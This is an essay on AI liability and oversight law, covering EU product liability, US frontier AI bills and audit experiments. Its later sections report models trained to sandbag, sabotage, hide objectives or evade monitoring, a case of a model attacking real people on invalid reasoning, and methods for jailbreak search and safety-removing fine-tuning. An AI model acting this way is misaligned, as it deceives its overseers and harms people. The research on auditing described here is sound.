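### One claim, with and without disclosure

Anna, an invented claimant, has diabetes and lives in Hamburg. In 2027 she buys a newly released app that reads her glucose sensor and uses a neural network to set the dose on her insulin pump. One evening it gives her seven units instead of the five she needs. She faints, falls and breaks her hip, and her losses come to €100,000. Seven units would have been a normal dose after a larger meal, so the number is not obviously wrong.

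Anna starts with Article 9, which lets a court order the maker to disclose relevant evidence once the claimant has shown that her claim is plausible. She has the pump's record of the dose, a blood test from the hospital and her doctor's opinion that she needed five units. She asks for the sensor readings the app received, its log of that evening, the maker's test results, complaints from other users and the version of the model she was using, which the maker has since replaced. The court can order only what is necessary and proportionate, and it must consider the maker's trade secrets. It can also make the company present the evidence in a form that people can understand. Reed Smith thinks the company may therefore have to organise the material as well as hand it over, which would be a big change in countries where litigants have had little access to each other's files.

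If the maker refuses to produce its files, the court presumes under Article 10 that the app was defective. The court also presumes that the defect caused the injury if the injury is typical of such a defect, and fainting is typical of too much insulin. The maker may rebut both presumptions, but its best evidence is probably in those files.

If the maker complies, the log may show that an update two days earlier made the app misread rising glucose levels. Anna can then prove the defect directly, and the maker cannot defend itself by showing that the app worked properly when it went on sale.

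The maker's engineers may also be unable to explain why the log shows ordinary readings going in and seven units coming out. The court must still presume a defect, a causal link or both if Anna shows that they are likely and if they remain excessively difficult for her to prove despite the disclosure, particularly because of technical or scientific complexity. The preamble mentions machine learning as a source of such difficulty and adds that a claimant can establish the difficulty without explaining the AI system's characteristics.

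Anna's expert runs the old version through 1,000 similar evenings to show that a defect is likely. It gives too much insulin on 60 of them, while a rival's app does so on 5. The comparison would not be enough by itself, since a product is not defective just because a better one exists. But together with the medical evidence it may well persuade the court, and the maker would then have to prove that the app was safe or that something else caused the fall.

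This makes opacity expensive for the maker. Suppose 50 people bring claims like Anna's in a year, and 20 of them had told the app they were eating a larger meal than they did. If the maker cannot tell those 20 cases from the rest, it may lose all 50 and pay €5 million. If it can show what happened in those 20, it pays €3 million. The maker should therefore be willing to spend up to €2 million a year on better logs, testing and research into its own model, even though no law requires it to make the model interpretable.

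However, Article 9 covers only evidence that the defendant has, so a company that never kept logs has arguably not refused to disclose them. Anna would have to rely on the presumption for excessive difficulty, or show that failing to keep logs broke a safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury. The AI Act requires records for high-risk systems, but the postponement of its high-risk rules makes that argument less useful for now. Like American discovery, Article 9 also cannot produce results from tests that nobody ran, although a maker that skipped them has less evidence for its defense.

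Anna's case would have been easier if the app had failed more obviously, for example by giving her fifty units. She could then have relied on a presumption of defect, which applies when an obvious malfunction causes harm in ordinary use. This resembles Ramakrishnan's malfunction doctrine but is tougher on the maker, because the court must presume the defect until the maker disproves it.

### The AI Liability Directive

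In September 2022, the European Commission proposed the product directive together with the AI Liability Directive, which would have covered claims that depend on fault. National law still governs those claims. The AI Liability Directive would have helped people sue deployers as well as developers, for any kind of harm that their country's law recognised.

It would have let courts order the developer or deployer of a high-risk AI system to disclose evidence, and presume that a company that refused had broken the duty of care in question. Under certain conditions, courts would also have presumed that a defendant's carelessness led to the AI system's output. Suppose a bank carelessly feeds old records into a credit-scoring system, which then turns down a carpenter who needs a loan to buy a machine, and he loses a €30,000 job. He could have demanded the bank's records and, if he showed that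 they were out of date, the court could have presumed that the bank's carelessness led to the refusal. He would still have had to prove that the refusal cost him the job, and his country's law would have had to allow compensation for a purely financial loss.

In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal. *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) reports that Commissioner Jozef Síkela blamed "a big reluctance by the Council", which represents national governments, and said that no agreement was in sight. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) links the withdrawal to the Commission's effort to simplify EU law and make European companies more competitive. Both explanations are probably true, since the Commission could easily drop a proposal that governments did not want.

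The argument resumed in the European Parliament in October 2026. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese socialist, called the withdrawal a big mistake. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member from the centre-right, answered that the AI Act already gives Europe a full set of rules. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, complained that people would hold a manufacturer liable if its phone charger exploded but would not hold AI companies liable. Her comparison will be weaker after December 9, when someone injured by a new AI system should have much the same claim as someone injured by a charger. She also wants a law that goes further and covers the testing and development of AI.

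Soares reports a better argument from Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the AI Act for the Parliament. Benifei said that fines under the Act can punish a company without compensating its victims, who still have to prove fault and causation. Businesses are especially exposed because they cannot claim under the product directive at all. Interviewed by Jahangir in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute said that members of the Parliament had noticed this gap after recent incidents with AI agents.

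The gap is smaller for some other harms. EU discrimination law already makes the defendant disprove discrimination once the victim has shown facts that suggest it, and people can claim compensation for breaches of data protection law. The gap is widest for financial losses, harm to companies, and accidents caused by a deployer carelessly using a product that was not defective.

### Strict liability, safe harbours or explanations

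Some critics think Europe should have avoided most of these problems of proof by adopting genuine strict liability. In 2020 the Parliament asked for a law under which the operator of a high-risk AI system would pay for harm without proof of carelessness or a defect, up to €2 million for death or injury, and would have to carry insurance. In *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*, a 2025 study for the Parliament's legal affairs committee, Andrea Bertolini also argued for strict liability for high-risk systems, and for making a single operator responsible so that victims would not have to work out which company in a long chain was to blame. Under such a rule, Anna would only have to prove that the app's dose made her faint.

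In *The European AI Liability Directives* (2023), the German law professor Philipp Hacker also criticized the 2022 proposals as "half-hearted" because they left victims to rely mainly on disclosure and narrow presumptions. But he would not apply strict liability to every high-risk system. A self-driving car is never supposed to hurt anyone, but a credit-scoring model that works perfectly will still lead a bank to refuse some applicants, and the bank could hardly lend if it had to compensate all of them.

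Hacker also argued for safe harbours and clear rules on explainability, but the directive contains neither. If a maker breaks a mandatory safety rule, a court may presume that its product is defective, but a maker that follows every rule gets no protection unless the rule itself made the product defective. A safe harbour would make costs more predictable, especially for small companies, and would reward companies that document their tests. But Anna would get nothing if the official standard for insulin apps turned out to be too low. The maker would also have little reason to exceed that standard, which is Weil's objection to relying on regulation.

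Clear rules on explainability seem more useful. A German judge can order the maker to present its evidence in an understandable form, but has no agreed standard for an adequate explanation of a neural network. One company might hand over a chart of the factors that influenced the dose, and another might supply thousands of test results. Without a rule, neither company knows in advance whether the court will accept its evidence or treat it as a refusal to disclose.

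Ljupcho Grozdanovski, a legal scholar at the University of Liège, focuses more on what happens in court than on what companies have to pay. In *The Explanations One Needs for the Explanations One Gives* (2024), he compared AI liability cases from around the world with the two proposed directives. He described reliance on presumptions as a "refuge of ignorance" and concluded that disclosure under the directives would mainly show whether a company had complied with its regulatory duties. He argues that a fair trial also requires explanations after the event of how the system works and why it produced the harmful result, because without them the parties cannot understand what caused the harm or argue about it effectively.

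His argument is strongest on behalf of the defendant. The directive lets the maker rebut every presumption, but the maker would struggle to do so if nobody can find out why the app chose seven units. His argument is also persuasive where the reason for a decision is itself the injury, as when someone suspects that an employer rejected her because of her race. The right to an explanation under European data protection law helps in some of those cases, but not in Anna's claim for a broken hip.

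But fairness does not always depend on knowing why a system did something. The tribunal in the Air Canada case and the jury in *Benavides* reached defensible decisions without knowing. An after-the-fact explanation can also be wrong. Like a lender, the maker could choose whichever attribution method gave the most convenient answer, such as that Anna's meal was to blame. A court that believed a convincing but false explanation would treat her less fairly than one that admitted it didn't know the cause and applied a presumption. Courts should therefore ask for explanations, but check them against the logs and repeated tests of the system before relying on them.

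### How strict the liability is

The directive is less strict than it sounds because the claimant must prove a defect. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and the court has to consider all the circumstances. Suppose a self-driving car hits a pedestrian, but its model has a tenth as many serious accidents as human drivers. The maker will argue that nobody is entitled to expect more safety than that. The pedestrian will reply that people may expect any car to brake for someone in plain view. If liability were truly strict, the maker would pay either way. Under the directive, the outcome depends on how the court describes the expectation, and evidence about what other makers achieved will influence it, which makes the argument close to the one in a negligence case.

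The Commission's 2018 evaluation found that just over half of the claims that failed under the 1985 law did so because of difficulty in proving a defect or its link to the damage. The new presumptions address this problem, but only for people who can afford to bring a case. Januschewsky notes that victims no longer have to bear the first €500 of property damage, yet few will hire an expert to recover the value of deleted photographs. Organisations can sue on behalf of many people at once, which would make small claims more worthwhile.

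A 2015 ruling by the Court of Justice could help people harmed by the same model. In a case about pacemakers and implanted defibrillators made by Boston Scientific, the court held that if devices in a production series have a potential defect, a court may treat each one as defective without proof that that particular device is faulty. The court stressed how much safety patients may expect from such devices, so the ruling may not extend to ordinary software. But it would fit Anna's app well, because every copy has the same weights. If one patient proved that the app gave too much insulin on 6% of evenings, the next could rely on much of the same evidence. The directive requires countries to publish final judgments from their higher courts, so later claimants should be able to find them.

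In practice, liability is nearly strict when a system obviously malfunctions or its maker withholds evidence. It is closer to negligence when a system does a difficult job with a low error rate. This boundary may differ between countries. Reed Smith reports that Finland and Sweden drafted less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties", which would make the presumption easier to obtain there. It adds that courts may have to decide whether the directive allows this. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026) warns that such differences could lead claimants to choose the country with the most favourable rules.

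## Frontier AI laws that require disclosure and inspection

Under the product liability directive, Anna can see the app maker's files only after the app has injured her. Newer laws make developers of frontier models disclose information before any accident, and a few would let outsiders examine the models. The American laws mostly concern catastrophic risk. California defines this as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon.

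### California, New York and Illinois

California's Senate Bill 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. If the developer of such a model has over $500 million in yearly revenue, it must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. When it releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. It may redact what it publishes to protect trade secrets or security.

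Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident to the office within 15 days, or tell the authorities within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. A model's deception of its developer to escape monitoring can count as an incident even if nobody is hurt. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

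SB 53 gives no one outside a company the right to test its models. Each company also writes its own framework, so it can limit its obligations under the framework by promising little. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released a coding model without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI denied this, and the dispute was largely about how to read an ambiguous passage in the framework. In November California sued OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, alleging that the company's safeguards were inadequate.

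New York's RAISE Act applies from January 1, 2027. The legislature first passed a version that would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that removed this ban and brought the law close to SB 53. Developers will have 72 hours to report incidents to a new office in the state's financial regulator, which is less time than SB 53 generally allows. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

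Illinois has also enacted a frontier law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that the Illinois law is the only one of the three that requires outside audits.

### Europe's power to examine a model

The EU's AI Act has applied to new general-purpose models since August 2, 2025, and developers have until August 2027 to make older ones comply. Article 53 requires a developer to document details such as the model's architecture, size and training methods, and to give the documents to the European Commission's AI Office on request. The developer must also publish a summary of the training data. Article 55 requires developers of models with "systemic risk" to test them, reduce the risks, secure them against theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model has systemic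 risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

To check compliance, the Commission can demand documents and information under Article 91. If those are not enough to judge whether a developer has complied, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". An API is the interface through which other software sends inputs to a model and receives its outputs.

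Source code is a list of instructions that programmers wrote, so it does not include a model's weights. The phrase "further appropriate technical means" is probably broad enough to cover them, but a developer could dispute that in court. A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules only since August 2, 2026, so there is not yet much record of enforcement.

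In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary code of practice that adds some detail to the Act. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, while Meta refused. Signatories agree to have qualified outsiders test a model with systemic risk, unless it is similar to one they have already shown to be safe or they cannot find suitable testers. They also agree to give independent evaluators free access, after release, to the most capable version of the model, its visible reasoning and the version with the fewest safety restrictions. Evaluation teams should get access to the model's internal activity where appropriate.

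The code leaves a lot of room for argument about what is appropriate. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access to make the discussion clearer. At the lowest, evaluators can only query the model and know little about it. At the highest, they have white-box access and comprehensive information about how the developer built the model.

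The EU AI Act's most explicit provision on access to a model's internals is in an annex on high-risk systems, not in its rules for frontier models. Some high-risk systems, mainly biometric ones such as face recognition, may need an outside assessor's approval before they are sold. If every other reasonable check has failed, the assessor can demand access to the trained model, "including its relevant parameters", which means its weights.

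### Two House bills

In June 2026, US Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would require large developers to hire federally licensed auditors, who would check twice a year whether the developer was following its framework and whether the framework was good enough. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* reports fines of up to $1 million a day. DLA Piper notes that these duties would expire after three years.

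In July Obernolte introduced a separate bill on frontier models, with Trahan among its sponsors. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, describes it as drawn from the earlier draft. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would divide developers into three groups:

- Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations would publish a report with each new model and report critical incidents within 72 hours.
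- A developer that had also spent at least $1 billion on AI and earned over $50 million in the past three years would publish a framework and hire an auditor each year to check that it complied.
- Above $10 billion in spending and $5 billion in revenue, a developer would also need a licensed organisation to judge whether its safeguards were adequate, with a report at least every six months. This would include the risks of models that the developer used only internally.

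Both kinds of auditor would have access to the developer's "materials, records, personnel, systems" and to other information they reasonably needed. The FRONTIER Act's access rules don't mention model weights, though a licensed organisation could argue that it needed them. Elsewhere, the Act lists "model weights" among the things that states could no longer require developers to open to auditors. If the developer limited the organisation's access, the organisation would have to describe the limits in its report, so officials would know what it had not seen.

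The bill would shield auditors from most lawsuits. A licensed organisation could be sued over a catastrophe only if someone died or was seriously injured and the plaintiff could prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Ramakrishnan would instead let victims sue a testing firm that did its job very badly. Under the bill, the main threat to a bad auditor is losing its licence. That might deter a firm with many clients, but the developer would choose and pay its own auditor, which gives every auditor a reason to be lenient.

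### Who could stop a release

Inspection is of little use unless someone can act on the findings. Under the FRONTIER Act, a licensed organisation that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order could last 45 days and a final one 90, with renewals. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years. The developer could ask the secretary for a hearing but, except for constitutional claims, could not go to court until the final order.

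Anthropic favoured a weaker power in a bill it had been circulating in Congress, which Politico published in October 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the government would have to show a court that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk before blocking it. Outside evaluators would not need a licence. The court requirement would protect developers from a mistaken or political order, but the government would have to prove its case about an opaque system when the danger was already imminent.

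A third proposal came from the Senate, where Republicans John Thune, the majority leader, and Ted Cruz were negotiating a bill with Democrat Amy Klobuchar in September but had not published a text. Rozen (2026) reported in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* that the bill would give developers a "duty of care" to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The commerce secretary might be able to request proof that a company was taking reasonable steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). The government could also block unsafe models, and companies could challenge its decisions in federal court.

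The Senate plan would let an official apply the standard of negligence law before an accident. The company would have to show what it was doing, but how much is unsettled. If written proof were enough, the plan would fall near the low end of the scale of access. But Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that Klobuchar wants developers to work with government experts to test and verify their models, which requires at least query access.

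### State law and the new Congress

The federal proposals would all limit what states can do. The Great American AI Act would bar states for three years from regulating the development of AI models. Trahan's office said that the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized" and that state attorneys general could enforce the federal standards. Brad Carson, who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called this a "generational mistake" because it would turn a minimum into a maximum. The Senate draft would override state AI laws, and Anthropic's bill would override some of them. Anthropic said the bill's wording on which laws it would override was not precise enough and promised to rewrite it.

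The FRONTIER Act is narrower. It would replace state rules on disclosure, audits and incident reports about catastrophic risk, and states could not impose "new substantive obligations" on developers in those areas. The word "new" makes it unclear whether California could still enforce SB 53. The bill would leave most liability for harm in place because states could keep general laws that do not single out AI developers. People could still sue for negligence or a defective product.

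None of these proposals is close to becoming law. The Senate talks had stalled by the end of September, when Cruz said a committee vote would have to wait until after the election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). In the House, eleven AI bills got through committee over the summer, but none had reached a floor vote by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Any bill that does not pass by early January will lapse.

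Democrats will then control both chambers. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to remain but thinks the change could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight. But President Trump can veto whatever they pass, and Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, argues that only light regulation is likely to survive. Some Democrats also want to use liability. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes a House draft that would make it easier to sue AI developers.

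In the meantime, the federal government relies on cooperation. Shortly before the Great American AI Act appeared, Trump signed an executive order setting up voluntary reviews of new frontier models by federal agencies, with a focus on cybersecurity. Companies that take part might give the government deeper access than any American law requires, but companies with something to hide have the most reason to decline.

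### How far in the law reaches

| Law or bill | Deepest access it clearly gives | Who gets it | Highest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (in force) | Documents and incident reports | The public and state officials | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Documents and incident reports | The public and state officials | $3 million for a repeat violation |
| EU AI Act (enforceable since August 2026) | Queries and source code, possibly weights | The Commission and its experts | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million |
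| Great American AI Act (draft) | An audit twice a year | Licensed auditors | $1 million a day |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Records, staff and systems, possibly weights | Auditors, some of them licensed | $1 million a day, or $10 million for defying an order |

None of the laws in the table requires a developer to make its model interpretable or to explain why it behaves as it does. A developer could satisfy them all with a model that nobody understands, provided it tested and documented the model properly. The Commission's right to ask for "further appropriate technical means" is the closest any law in force comes to giving regulators access to a frontier model's internals. The Commission may use this power, but it does not have to inspect models routinely.

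The fines also differ more than they seem to. A developer with €20 billion in turnover that refused an inspector access for a year could owe €600 million in Europe and about $365million under the FRONTIER Act. If a breach of SB 53 counted as one violation, the fine would be at most $1 million, which may be less than the cost of running a required safety test.

### Why auditors want the weights

The best-known argument for going further is *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, by Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024). They argue that auditors who can only query a model may miss serious faults and will struggle to find the causes of the ones they notice. White-box access gives auditors better ways to attack the model, retrain it and study its internal activity.

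Suppose an auditor is looking for a string of 20 tokens, or word fragments, that makes a model ignore its safety training. If the model's vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, there are a million ways to change one token in the string. An auditor who can only query the model has to try them one at a time. With the weights, she can calculate a gradient, which estimates the effect of each of the million changes at once, and then test only the few hundred most promising.

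Retraining can show whether a model has lost a dangerous ability or merely learned to refuse. Qi and colleagues (2023) removed much of the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by retraining it on ten examples, for less than 20 cents. They used a service that OpenAI sold to ordinary customers, so auditors can sometimes run this kind of test without access to the weights. But an auditor who cannot retrain the model learns little about what a thief could do with a stolen copy.

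Inspecting a model's internal activity matters most if the model can distinguish tests from ordinary use. Such a model may behave well for the auditor and worse for its users, and more queries will not necessarily reveal the difference. Interpretability tools can sometimes detect that a model has identified a test. In a 2025 experiment at Anthropic, three teams with access to a model's weights and training data found its hidden objective, while a fourth team without that access did not.

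Casper and colleagues also want auditors to see what they call "outside-the-box" information, such as training data, code and the developer's own test results. This information is often easier to provide and understand than white-box access to the model. For example, an auditor who reads that the developer's staff abandoned a test halfway through knows where to look without examining the model's gradients.

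### Objections to deeper access

Weights are worth stealing because anyone who has them can run the model without the developer's safeguards, and the developer cannot get them back. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) listed 38 ways an attacker might take them. Every auditor with a copy would be another target. But auditors do not need copies, because they could run their tools on the developer's own servers or work in a secure room on its premises, as Casper and colleagues suggest.

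Trade secrets raise a similar problem. Roll Call reports that NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, complained that the Great American AI Act's "aggressive auditing regime" could put trade secrets at risk. The FRONTIER Act would let a developer restrict the yearly compliance auditor's note-taking and require the auditor to work on site. Restrictions that tight could make serious testing impossible, because an auditor has to save thousands of results to compare them. The bill is more sensible about the licensed organisations, since a developer could impose only reasonable restrictions on them, narrowly tailored to protecting its secrets.

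A shortage of expertise is harder to fix. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors seem to have expected one, because the duty to hire a licensed organisation would begin up to a year after the government had licensed one able to take on a client. If nobody qualified, the duty would never start. White-box access makes the shortage worse, because fewer people can interpret a model's internal activity than can read a safety report. Giving auditors the right to inspect a model more closely when documents or queries give them a reason, much as Article 92 does, would be better than requiring a full white-box audit of every model.

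Deeper access also would not help if the law held developers to a low standard. Under the FRONTIER Act, safeguards are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The model in Ramakrishnan's example carries an expected harm of $4 billion if its developer spends nothing on safety. If its expected benefits were $20 billion, it would pass on a literal reading of the bill, even though spending $200 million would prevent 95% of that harm. An auditor with access to every weight and document could confirm those figures and still have to approve the model. Strict liability would give a rich enough developer a reason to spend the $200 million.

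## Audit experiments: what inspectors find inside a model

To test how much inspectors can learn about a model, researchers have planted secrets in models and asked other people, or other AI systems, to find them. White-box access helped in some tests and made little difference in others, and retraining a model sometimes revealed more than examining it did.

### How researchers read a model

Each layer of a language model turns every word or word fragment it processes into a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. The simplest way to interpret them is with a probe, a formula that estimates one fact from the activations. To build a probe for lying, a researcher has the model write thousands of true and false statements and records the activations, *h*, for each. She then fits coefficients, *w*, and a constant, *b*, so that the score *w·h* + *b* is above zero for the false statements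 and below zero for the true ones. A high score on new text means that the activations resemble those recorded for the false statements, but it doesn't prove that the model is lying. If most of the false statements happened to be about history, a high score may only indicate that the new text is about history too.

A probe finds only what somebody thought to look for. Learned features can turn up surprises. Researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild activations from a dictionary of directions, *dᵢ*, using only a few at a time:

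*h* ≈ Σ *fᵢdᵢ*, where most of the strengths *fᵢ* are zero.

Each direction is a feature, and researchers label it by reading the passages that activate it most, such as passages about AI regulation. An active feature is evidence that the model was representing the topic in its label, but the label is an interpretation, and the activation doesn't show what the model did with the topic.

Researchers have to change something inside a model to show that it caused the model's behaviour. Suppose they suspect that a coding agent deletes files because a feature for "access denied" is active. They can run the task 100 times as normal and 100 times with the feature switched off. If deletions fall from 40 to 5, the feature helped to cause them, at least in that task. To trace a computation, researchers look for such effects across many parts of the network and map which parts influence which. A lawsuit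 over why an agent acted as it did would need causal evidence like this, which takes the most work to produce. Steering is a rougher version of these experiments, in which researchers push the activations towards or away from a concept, such as honesty, and see how the model's answers change.

### Models with planted secrets

In an auditing game, one team gives a model a hidden fault and another team tries to find it. The best-known game is a 2025 Anthropic experiment by Samuel Marks and colleagues. According to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), they trained a model to exploit the system that scored its answers, then trained it to conceal this. Three teams found the fault, and a fourth, which had neither the weights nor the training data, failed. The result is weaker evidence for white-box access than it looks, because the lack of training data alone might explain why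 the fourth team failed, and a single failure could be bad luck.

In a follow-up, *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), Trenton Bricken and colleagues gave the same puzzle to an AI auditor and found that interpretability tools and a tool for searching the training data were both key to solving it. In one example, the auditor used interpretability to form a suspicion that a model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed it by testing the model. But the auditor solved the Marks puzzle only 13% of the time working alone, and 42% of the time when the researchers pooled the findings of many runs. Even these figures may overstate its ability, since the researchers had developed the auditor on the same puzzle.

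Human auditors did badly in a harder game that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, ran with outside partners. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) studied models that sandbag, which means they hide their abilities by doing badly on tests. Undetected sandbagging would undermine a frontier law that relies on a developer's own risk assessments. One team trained five models, two of which sandbagged. After 160 person-hours, the auditors had classified only one of the five correctly, when coin tosses would have averaged 2.5. They missed one sandbagger and wrongly flagged all three models that weren't sandbagging.

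Probes correctly indicated deception in one sandbagging model across many tests and were much more effective than studying its answers. But the probes also reacted to harmless habits that the first team had added, such as overusing double negatives, so the auditors found it hard to know which results to trust. In a second phase they were allowed to retrain the models, and their score rose to two out of five. Retraining on a single correct answer from the test restored a sandbagging model's full abilities every time, though it sometimes also improved models that weren't sandbagging. A regulator wouldn't need to work out which models were sandbagging to use this method. It could require developers to retrain every model this way before testing it for dangerous abilities, and judge the model by the higher score.

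Auditors do much better when nobody has trained a model to hide its faults. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data, and mixed them with two harmless ones. An Anthropic researcher, working with an AI auditor, sorted all five correctly within two hours by looking at what the models did in simulated tasks. The AI auditor alone flagged only one saboteur. It had found clear evidence against the other two, but averaging its scores over about 2,100 conversations hid that evidence. Both models would have passed under a law that set a maximum average score.

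In AuditBench, a much larger test, Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. They gave each version one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in discussions of policy, and trained it not to confess. An AI auditor investigated every version 16 times with each set of tools. An investigation succeeded if any of the auditor's ten final guesses was right. The three best sets of tools used another AI model to write many varied prompts.

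| What the auditor could use besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Prompts that had the model continue raw text | 58.0% |
| Prompts that had the model write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Prompts that supplied the start of the model's answer | 51.6% |
| White-box steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

Steering the models towards honesty hurt the audits because the models often confessed to faults they did not have, and the auditor wasted time on them. Other white-box tools were more useful. White-box tools raised the success rate from 40% to 47% on average on the model versions that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by nearly four percentage points on the versions trained most strongly against confessing.

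The auditor also failed to follow up on good clues. One version cheated at programming by writing code that passed only the tests it was given. The learned features pointed to competitive programming, but the auditor kept asking general questions about puzzles and coding. The auditor ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and a more capable one might have made the connection.

These results weaken Casper and colleagues' argument that auditors need white-box access, because better ways of asking questions helped more here than seeing the internals. But a developer's usual interface may not let customers feed a model raw text or make it write the user's side of a conversation, so a law that guaranteed auditors only that interface could rule out the most successful tools. Casper and colleagues' argument for letting auditors retrain models has better support, since retraining was the most effective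 detection method in the sandbagging game.

### Clearer neurons, less reliable reasoning

Reading a model's internals may be getting easier. Anthropic (2023) wrote that the neuron, one of the small units that make up a network, turned out "not to be a natural unit for human understanding", because many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. Researchers therefore turned to learned features. But in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that a model's neurons describe its computations as compactly as learned features do, and they used neurons to trace what caused particular outputs. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that most neurons are understandable even in models with trillions of parameters. The next month, Anthropic's researchers reported that a neuron rarely contributes two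 unrelated concepts at once.

Examining neurons directly could make expert evidence easier to check. Two experts who train separate dictionaries of features may get different dictionaries, but neurons are part of the model, so both sides in a lawsuit would be examining the same thing, though they could still disagree about what it meant. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, mentions a neuron in BERT, an older language model, that seemed to represent one simple concept until researchers tried a different set of texts. Henry also quotes the Goodfire essay's caveats, including that its figures come from "preliminary audits" and that its one graph of a trillion-parameter model shows a hand-picked part.

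Visible reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by researchers from several leading labs and institutes, said it offered an unusual opportunity to catch bad intentions, but one that might not last. There were good reasons for optimism then. OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* found that a monitor that read a model's reasoning did better than one that saw only its actions. OpenAI also found that models were surprisingly bad at controlling what their reasoning revealed, even when told to.

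By December 2026, however, AISI's tests of new models showed that many of the properties that let people oversee models were weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*). One reason is that models can do more reasoning without writing it down. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with no written working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model in the tests could manage only six-minute problems. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found in November 2026 that this ability closely follows improvements in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, so better models will probably have more of it.

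OpenAI has also reported that the reasoning of its new model, Astra, contains less incriminating information about the model's misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning did. The essay *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes this finding from Astra's system card, the document describing OpenAI's tests of the model. The essay argues that OpenAI has no promising replacement for reading this reasoning, although the company is investing in other methods.

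A model's reasoning can also mislead an investigator who has the full text. In July 2026, during an AISI test of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, the model tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues reran the situation in simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were simulated. It also attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. A court that read only the reasoning might mistake the attack for an honest error, and the developer would have an incentive to encourage that interpretation.

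In *Suspicious Minds*, O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue that developers should not make AI more capable if doing so makes it harder to scrutinise. Interpretability might make up for some of the lost scrutiny, even if it remains unreliable. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind whom Henry quotes, calls it one layer of defence among several, which adds something as long as it doesn't fail in the same cases as the others. A probe that misses half of all deception is still useful if it catches some of what a reader of the model's visible reasoning would miss.

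### Releases and investigations

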